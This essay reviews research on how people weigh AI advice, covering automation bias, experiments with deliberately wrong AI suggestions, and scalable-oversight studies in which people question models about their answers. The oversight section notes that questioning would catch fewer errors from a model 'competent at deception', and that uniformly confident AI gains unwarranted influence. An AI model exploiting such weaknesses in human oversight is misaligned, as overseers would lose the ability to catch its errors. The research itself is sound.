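Psychologists call the tendency to give one's own estimate too much weight egocentric discounting. Its cause matters to overseers because each of the main explanations suggests a different remedy. Judges may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. If so, an adviser who explained its reasoning should get more weight. Judges may instead anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it, in which case showing them the advice earlier might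 help. They may also believe that they are better than the adviser, in which case they need to know how accurate each of them really is. These explanations are compatible, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out about the first two.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that thinking they are better than the adviser does not fully explain why people give advice too little weight. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants on average, so the ideal weight on the advice was about 0.5, but participants gave it only 0.36. Yet they estimated the advisers' accuracy at 56% and their own at 55%, when both were really right about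 45% of the time.

In Zonca and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave a weight below 0.5 even to an adviser who was right 20 percentage points more often than they were. They gained 16 points of accuracy from that adviser but would have done 6 points better by copying the adviser's answers. In a second experiment, participants were told their own accuracy and the adviser's before each block of trials, and they still discounted the advice.

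An adviser's average confidence also influenced participants about as much as its accuracy did, although high average confidence was not a sign of accuracy in this task. Participants gave too little weight to whether an adviser was more confident than usual on a particular trial, which was informative. An AI system that always sounds confident could gain influence in the same way.

Misplaced confidence in one's own judgment may still play a part in other settings. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. The employees then saw a portfolio recommended by an AI model and could revise their own. Afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%. Those who were mistaken changed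 their portfolios as much as other employees did, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation. They reported this belief after making their revisions, so it may have been a justification rather than a cause.

The same experiment offers some evidence on whether judges discount advice because they lack the adviser's reasons. Choi and colleagues gave half the participants a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. Those participants followed the AI somewhat more closely, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A fuller explanation might have had a larger effect.

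*Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011) tested two of the explanations for why people overweight their own opinions, unequal access to reasons and egocentric beliefs, against each other. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged the estimates when combining those of other people, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy in both situations. Neither explanation could adequately account for the overweighting. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* predicts discounting when high confidence in the first answer is combined with low trust in the advice. This helps identify which judges will discount advice but doesn't explain why so many do.

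### What a recorded first answer does

If judges used advice poorly because they anchored on an answer they had stated, those who never stated one should use it better. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested this with estimates of the calories in 20 foods. In their first study, some of the 67 students wrote down their own estimate, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. The rest saw six other people's estimates, but with a letter in place of the food's name, so they could not form their own opinion.

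The students who knew which food they were judging reduced their average error from 91 calories to 76. Those who didn't know had an average error of 66, though they were less confident in their answers. Averaging all six estimates would have given an error of 55. The students who knew the food kept their first estimate in 52.5% of cases. Although they had six opinions to use, their final estimates were about as accurate as the average of any two.

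In the second study, nobody stated an estimate before seeing the advice. The students who knew the food again had an average error of 76, against 66 for those who did not. Even an unstated opinion was therefore enough to make people use advice badly. They may have anchored on a silent estimate, or trusted only the advisers who agreed with it. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* supports the second possibility, because judges who saw two, four or eight opinions heavily discounted those far from their own.

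Overseers may still want judges who have opinions. The estimates in the calorie studies came from a random sample of people who knew the food and were trying to be right. A judge with no view of the case would be just as ready to accept advice from a panel that was entirely wrong.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies that varied whether participants saw advice before or after forming their own judgment. People who saw the advice first adjusted away from it, and fewer of their estimates than the other group's ended up close to it. The effect depended on how much confidence they had in the advice.

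*Some Advice on Advice*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, reports that people who answered before seeing advice gave more accurate final answers than people who saw the advice first. Those who answered first were less influenced by bad advice and did not move away from good, moderate advice. Both groups did better than people who received no advice.

Recording an unaided verdict can therefore change the assisted verdict, and not only by making people stubborn. This is a problem for the before-and-after design, where all participants commit to an answer before they see the advice. A rater who opens the AI's analysis first, as many would in ordinary work, is more like Rader's other group. If Rader's results carry over, before-and-after experiments make judges look better at handling advice than they would be on the job. Her results are also a reason to consider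 requiring judges to answer before they see the advice.

A judge who thinks first may also bias the advice. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue that people who have thought harder about a decision are more likely to mention their own view when they ask for advice. The adviser may then anchor on it. In *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (2024), they found that people who mention their view benefit less from averaging it with the advice, because the two estimates share errors. A rater who types "I think this is accurate, do you agree?" into a chatbot may similarly get a less independent opinion than one who just asks whether the sentence is accurate.

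### Whether people treat AI advisers differently

Some earlier studies found that people avoided algorithms even when the algorithms performed better. Others, including *Algorithm Appreciation* by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), found that people gave more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cites evidence that professional forecasters relied on algorithms less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

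Experiments published in 2026 put the weight of AI advice close to the older average:

| Task | Adviser | Weight or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, pooled | Various | 0.39 |
| Direction of moving dots | Artificial agents | 0.36 |
| City forecasts | Company AI system | 0.38 |
| City forecasts | Personal AI assistant | 0.41 |
| City forecasts | Human expert | 0.44 |
| Pension portfolios | GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o | 0.37 |

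The ranking of the three advisers in Liu and Sinchaisri's city-forecast experiment, which had 69 participants, is not reliable. The table averages the weights within each participant and then across participants. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead fitted one weight per adviser to all the forecasts at once, the company AI came first, at 0.65, and the other two tied at 0.55. That method gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast, so people probably moved proportionally further in those cases. Each adviser also appeared in only two single-adviser rounds, always on the same tasks and in the same order. The researchers fixed the recommendations in advance, so the experiment compared labels rather than real advisers.

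The pension figure comes from a stronger design. Choi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio recommendation from an AI. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Some people would have changed their portfolio on a second attempt even without advice, but that should have happened equally in both groups, so the 37% reflects the effect of the advice.

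Responses also varied around that average. Nineteen percent of participants changed nothing. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, going about halfway. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve the return they could expect for that risk. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison. It also took place in spring 2024, so it can't show how people would respond to the much stronger models available now.

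None of these experiments suggests that people simply defer to an AI when the advice is a number. Yes/no questions are different because the judge can't move partway toward the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. They then saw predictions and written explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and answered again. Unaided, participants were right 64% of the time.

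Participants with one adviser switched in 54% of disagreements about income, 43% of those about dating and 33% of those about reoffending. They were poor at telling good advice from bad. They adopted 59% of right advice and 51% of wrong advice on income, and 42% of right advice and 44% of wrong advice on dating. The ratio of *r* to *w* in the basic formula was about 1.2 for income and slightly below 1 for dating, compared with 1.7 in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled.

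Participants did somewhat better with three advisers than with one. Their average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and their accuracy on dating also improved, but there was no clear gain on reoffending. Five advisers were no better than three. Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. The next table shows how often participants with three advisers gave up their own answer when the majority disagreed with them.

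| Task | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Participants were far more willing to follow a unanimous panel than a split one, but no better at recognising when it was wrong. On income questions, they abandoned a right answer 79% of the time when all three advisers contradicted it, and 40% of the time when one adviser agreed with them. Some of this deference was sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate overall. Unanimous mistakes were rare, so the figures for them are imprecise. The researchers also did not assign the splits at random.

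*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict, and place some confidence in agreement even when the opinions are not independent. That confidence is more dangerous when advisers share their errors, as language models often do. Three copies of one model could therefore persuade a judge more than three independent advisers who disagree, while providing much less information.

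### What the weight of advice leaves out

A judge can move away from advice. Someone who estimates 100, hears 160 and revises to 90 has given the advice a negative weight, but researchers usually record it as zero. Bailey and colleagues warn that this biases the average weight upwards. This practice also makes ordinary inconsistency look like advice-taking. Suppose a judge first estimates 100, ignores advice of 160, and then answers 110 in half of cases and 90 in the other half. The true average weight is zero, but if negative weights are recorded as zero, the average is about 0.08.

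Advice can also change a judge's confidence without changing the verdict. For example, a judge who was barely sure that a sentence was accurate may become certain after an AI agrees. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that researchers have defined heeding advice too narrowly by focusing on single best guesses, and that advice can make overconfidence worse. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, participants became more confident after advice in most conditions. An overseer who looks only for changed verdicts would miss this increase in confidence, which may make the judge less likely to ask for a second opinion.

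Most experiments also deliver the advice automatically. When Liu and Sinchaisri made people type a ten-character code within eight or ten seconds to see the personal AI's forecast, participants obtained it in only about a quarter of rounds. Some didn't try, and others ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 participants didn't obtain it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. A tool's influence in practice depends on how often people consult it as well as how much weight they give its advice.

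People's willingness to accept advice may also change with repeated use. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. They accepted more if the AI advised on only some of the decisions, whereas people who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. The weight people give advice in one short session may therefore be a poor guide to how experienced raters will behave after months with the same tool.

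The advice is usually very simple. Participants communicated with the adviser through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets in the meta-analysis, and face to face in only two. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* observes that in most of these studies the judge just sees another person's estimate, which is not advice in the strict sense of an opinion that someone offers in order to help.

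An AI fact-checker gives a judge more than a bare number. It quotes sources, explains its reasoning and can answer objections, which can help the judge catch its mistakes but can also make it more persuasive. The weight of 0.39 was measured for bare numbers, so it is weak evidence about which effect will be stronger. It also doesn't show how judges respond to deliberately wrong advice or to an adviser trying to secure a particular verdict.

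## Experiments in which machine advice is wrong

To study how people respond to a machine's mistakes, researchers usually have to design an adviser that is wrong on chosen cases and see whether people follow it. Because they know which advice is wrong, they can measure how much it worsens people's judgments, provided they also know how those people would have done alone.

### Errors of omission and commission

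*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces work on automation bias to aviation. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how people monitor a flight with an automated aid, and distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the aid fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite evidence against it.

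In a 1999 experiment, students monitored a simple flight simulation. Some had a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed events that it did not report. They also followed its directions when these contradicted gauges that the researchers had described as fully accurate. Students without the aid monitored the simulation better. A 1998 study found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a simulator, though pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation made fewer.

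### What a missing unaided reading hides

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment on wrong AI advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison.

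| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists clearly paid attention to the suggestions. But the experiment compared assisted readings only with other assisted readings, so the 60-point difference in the top row does not measure the harm from wrong advice alone. If the least experienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 55 points. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard and they would have rated only 30% correctly, the drop was about 10 points.

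The experiment also cannot show how many radiologists changed their minds, because it recorded no first opinions. The most experienced radiologists may have been better at rejecting bad suggestions, or simply more accurate on their own. There were only five of them, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

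In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers found something suspicious in 23 of 30 readings with the AI and 11 of 30 without it. A researcher who had only the assisted readings could have attributed all 23 to the AI. Very experienced readers found something suspicious in 11 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

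Those were errors of commission. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested errors of omission by comparing ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The readers also looked at these cases less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. This suggests that at least some of them searched less carefully when the AI flagged nothing, rather than only weighing its opinion against their own.

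People may not defer to machines more than to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Radiographers' answers before and after AI feedback

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recorded participants' answers before and after AI advice. Fifty-four student and 40 qualified radiographers judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced an AI system, and later its yes/no diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The system was real but inaccurate, diagnosing only 12 of the 21 examinations correctly.

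| Cases and participants | Correct before AI feedback | Correct after all feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Rainey and colleagues report the gain with right advice as statistically significant, but not the loss with wrong advice. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their answer in 33% of responses, compared with 19% for qualified radiographers.

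The examinations that the AI got wrong were easier for people, who unaided judged 62% of them correctly and only 49% of the others. With the AI's advice, their accuracy fell to 57.5% on the examinations it got wrong and rose to 62.6% on the others, and these two changes differ by about 18 points. In this case, researchers with only the assisted readings would have seen a gap of about 5 points and might have concluded that it hardly mattered whether the AI was right.

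However, the before and after figures are not quite comparable, because participants gave their first answers one image at a time, while their last answer covered a whole examination of two or more images. Seeing the other views may have improved some answers regardless of the AI. That would exaggerate the gain from correct advice and hide part of the loss from wrong advice.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they changed their judgments, which a before-and-after comparison alone doesn't explain. When they changed a mammogram's category, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their own first judgment, or that the reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in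 the AI. The reasons are self-reported, but they suggest that residents more often reexamined the image when they changed the category than when they changed only their confidence.

### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested the effect of wrong advice from a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT, but hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

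In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right, about 25 points above the unaided group, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points below (15 in the paper's abstract). Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

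Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the tempting answer without help. The unaided group got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Dividing the 14-point fall in accuracy by the 53% of puzzles on which people consulted a chatbot that was wrong gives a better estimate, about 27 points. This assumes that the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it. So out of 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, about 80 ended with the participant giving that answer, but the net loss was only about 27 right answers. The data also don't show how much scrutiny people applied, because someone who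 thinks through a wrong explanation and finds it convincing gives the same answer as someone who copies it.

The second experiment added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, and unaided accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice stayed at about 59 points, and there was no reliable sign that people became less selective about which advice they followed.

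In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group. This looks like better resistance to bad advice, but much of it may be better puzzle-solving:

| Condition | Correct unaided | Correct when the chatbot was wrong |
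|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points in the first row and 19 in the second. The difference could be chance, since each participant answered only one puzzle unaided. But in both conditions, accuracy with wrong advice was about 71–72% of unaided accuracy, so there is little evidence that the incentives reduced the proportional harm. The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and overseers can rarely offer immediate feedback on work that is hard to check.

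### Losing the answer "I don't know"

A judge who can't tell whether an answer is right can help an overseer more by admitting it than by guessing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice discourages such admissions. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

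In the first four experiments, participants with AI access chose whether to see the AI's answer. In the last, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing if they declined to answer. The table shows how often participants declined.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money at stake | AI, with money at stake |
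|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (automatic advice) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. AI access raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the second experiment, the only one that measured it.

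In the third experiment, people with no AI and no money at stake said "I don't know" to 32 of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. With AI, they said "I don't know" to 2, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 correspond to the fall in "I don't know" responses and 17 to the fall in right answers. Counting only switches from right to wrong would therefore miss most of this harm.

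Financial incentives made people more careful but did not restore their willingness to decline questions. Among people with AI available, incentives raised accuracy from 7–11% to 14–17%, and those who could choose whether to get advice asked for it somewhat less often. They still answered far too many questions. At the accuracy rates in the third experiment, people with AI would lose about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without it.

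Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible reliance on a good tool. The tool did prove to be a bad one for these questions, but participants didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. Someone who had usually found chatbots right on factual questions could reasonably expect the same here. Other models the researchers checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, although all of them failed on the hardest. Whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right remains untested. If they do, their answers would often improve, but an overseer would lose a signal that the judge had no independent basis for the verdict.

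### Error rates set by design

The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's 40 test cases, 43% of Rainey's examinations, about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of the film questions. Researchers need many errors to study how people respond to them, but the resulting totals are a poor guide to ordinary use. Sánchez makes this point about Dratsch's experiment, where the error rate was far higher than in systems used clinically.

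A more useful approach is to take the effects of right and wrong advice separately and weight them by a realistic error rate. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the net change in accuracy is

(1 − *e*) × gain from right advice − *e* × loss from wrong advice

The table applies this to Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where the gain was 25.2 points and the loss 14.3.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Points added by right advice | Points lost to wrong advice | Net change |
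|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.9 | 0.7 | +23.2 |
| 20% | 20.2 | 2.9 | +17.3 |
| 50% | 12.6 | 7.2 | +5.4 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 11.4 | −6.4 |

On these figures, the chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before access to it lowered overall accuracy.

The calculation rests on the doubtful assumption that people respond to each piece of advice in the same way however often the adviser is wrong. Frequent errors can make people more cautious. In Rainey's experiment, students' trust in AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale, and qualified radiographers' from 3.9 to 3.2. If errors are rare, people may check less, and a larger share of the errors could go unnoticed. A chatbot will also mislead more people if it gives the most tempting wrong answer than if it makes an obvious mistake.

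### Whether later unaided judgment stays clean

The comparisons so far have used the unaided verdict to measure the effect of advice. That works only if earlier advice hasn't already influenced the verdict. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested for such influence with a simulated medical task. Participants saw images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictitious disease according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled each image. It was right about most of them but always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light.

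People could do this task easily without help. In the second experiment, unaided participants misclassified only 6% of the images that the AI always got wrong, while participants with the AI misclassified 35%. After the researchers removed the AI, participants who had used it still misclassified 18% of such images, compared with 5% for those who had never had it. In the third experiment, people who started with the AI misclassified 37% with it and 33% after it was removed, a drop that could be due to chance.

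Participants may have needed time to start paying close attention again, or they may have learned to apply the AI's mistake as a rule. Some evidence favours the second explanation. After they stopped using the AI, participants also saw images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct diagnosis. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 out of 5 of these images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 for people who had not used it yet.

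Many participants followed the AI despite knowing that it made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% said they had noticed errors. Practice didn't protect them either. People who began unaided misclassified 7% of the critical images, then 37% once the AI arrived. (Answering each case before seeing the advice is a different precaution, which this experiment did not test.)

Carry-over of this kind can make a harmful adviser look nearly harmless. If a researcher compared only the assisted and later unaided verdicts of people who started with the AI, the error rates would be 37% and 33%, so the AI would appear to add 4 percentage points. It added 30 points compared with people who had not yet seen its advice. A crossover study would average the results from both starting orders and report about 17. The same problem can arise in a before-and-after design, because a judge who records an unaided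 verdict on the fiftieth case has already seen advice on 49 others. As the judge absorbs the adviser's errors, fewer verdicts change after the advice, and an overseer could mistake this for growing independent agreement.

How long the effect lasts is unclear. Vicente and Matute write of an influence "in the long term", but participants began the unaided phase straight after the assisted one, within a single session. They were also learning an invented task and received no feedback on their answers in the main phases. The experiments therefore don't show that an experienced professional would permanently acquire an AI's errors. They also didn't test the separate question of whether doctors lose skill after months of using AI.

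### Warnings about AI error

A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether a warning at the start reduces the carry-over. In the first of its three experiments, one group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was told that 80% were correct, and a third was given neither figure. On the images that the AI always got wrong, the first group's error rate was 13% with the AI and 7% after it was removed, compared with 20% and 13% for the second group and 29% and 19% for the third. The researchers conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

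The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second experiment, warned participants misclassified about 17% of the critical images with the AI and 14% afterwards, compared with about 30% and 28% for participants who received no warning. The third added a group that never had the AI:

| Group in the third experiment | Errors in the first phase, while the AI advised the other two groups | Errors in the second phase, with no AI |
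|---|---|---|
| Warned, with AI | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned, with AI | 35% | 24% |
| Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Here the warning made little difference while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that never had AI, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced carry-over. But testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly. Warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones after the AI was removed in all three experiments, so a warning probably helps somewhat. However, its effect on later judgment is uncertain, and it does little to prevent errors while the AI is giving advice.

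Longer training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

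A general warning also leaves the judge with the hardest part of the task, which is checking each case to find out whether the AI is wrong. In the first warning experiment, participants who received no figure estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%. They nonetheless made the most errors on the images where the AI was wrong.

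## Assisted and unassisted evaluators of AI output

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, researchers chose in advance which advice would be wrong. Studies of scalable oversight usually use mistakes made by a real AI system and test whether people with AI help can catch them. The adviser is often the same model that produced the work, so its advice may repeat the mistakes in the work.

### Critics and chatbots

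Some of the earliest work used critics, models that point out faults in another model's output. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI. People with CriticGPT did better than people working alone, but as Jain and colleagues note, person and critic together did not outperform the critic by itself. The people did, however, filter out some of the bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

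Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported a more hopeful result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who answered hard questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot scored higher than unaided people or the chatbot alone. The questions tested factual knowledge or reading comprehension. Participants said they cross-examined the chatbot and asked it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

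Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern, in which longer questioning went with worse answers. On the factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent 4.5 messages on average, and people who ended with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a replication the gap was wider, at 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

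A person who answers the questions they know and copies a chatbot on the rest can outscore both the chatbot and their own unaided work, without anyone detecting a mistake. Suppose the person knows the answer to 40 of 100 questions, and the chatbot is right on 75% of any batch. If the person answers those 40 and copies the chatbot on the other 60, the pair gets 85 right. The gain over the chatbot alone comes entirely from questions that the person gets right and the chatbot would get wrong, so it shrinks as models improve. The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) warns that the strategy "fails to provide meaningful oversight when model capability increases".

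Message counts are weak evidence that people used this strategy, because people send more messages about questions they find hard, and they get more of those wrong however well they interrogate the chatbot. On the reading questions, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy, so Recchia and colleagues' explanation may not account for the result on those questions.

### Questioning the model about its own answer

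Recchia and colleagues' first experiment deliberately used questions that few participants could answer alone. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, questioned the model without access to the web, and then gave final probabilities. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

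Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying its answers.

Participants ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong. Combined with their overall accuracy, this implies that in every 100 questions they ended up disagreeing with about 9 wrong model answers and about 13 right ones. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. With the average shift, someone who began undecided would have ended about 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

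In 40 of the 72 successes, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from the model's replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the researchers the wrong one earlier. The other 12 did not depend on skilful questioning. For example, some participants succeeded without learning anything useful, and a few seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Questioning therefore exposed the model's mistake in about a fifth of the cases where there was one. It would probably expose fewer mistakes in a model that held a false belief consistently or was competent at deception.

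Half the participants first read the model's arguments for each of the two answers. These people moved less towards the model's own answer, and they were more accurate when it was wrong, a comparison Recchia and colleagues had not planned. This group's overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who did not see the arguments, but its improvement was not significantly greater. Its final probabilities were less accurate by a standard scoring rule. A judge who strongly trusts the model scores well when it is right on three questions out of four, so this rule can favour a judge who defers over one who looks for errors.

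### Twenty minutes of research

In the second experiment, people had web access and more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, again on law, medicine and Lojban. For each question, participants gave one probability before reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, another after reading them, and a final one after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

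Participants without the list were right 74% of the time and those with it 73%, so neither group beat GPT-4. Participants with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answers when those answers were right, but no less when the answers were wrong. The list may have been the problem, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suspect that confirming any of GPT-4's claims made participants more confident, whether or not the claim was relevant to the choice.

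One of the questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 also translated the opening words, which were the same in both. A participant who looked those up would find GPT-4's translation of them correct but learn nothing about which sentence to choose.

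Research should on average reduce an ideal reasoner's confidence in a wrong answer. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that participants misjudged what they found. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only about 12 of the 48 questions, so misleading, easily found web pages on a few topics could have caused some of the rise.

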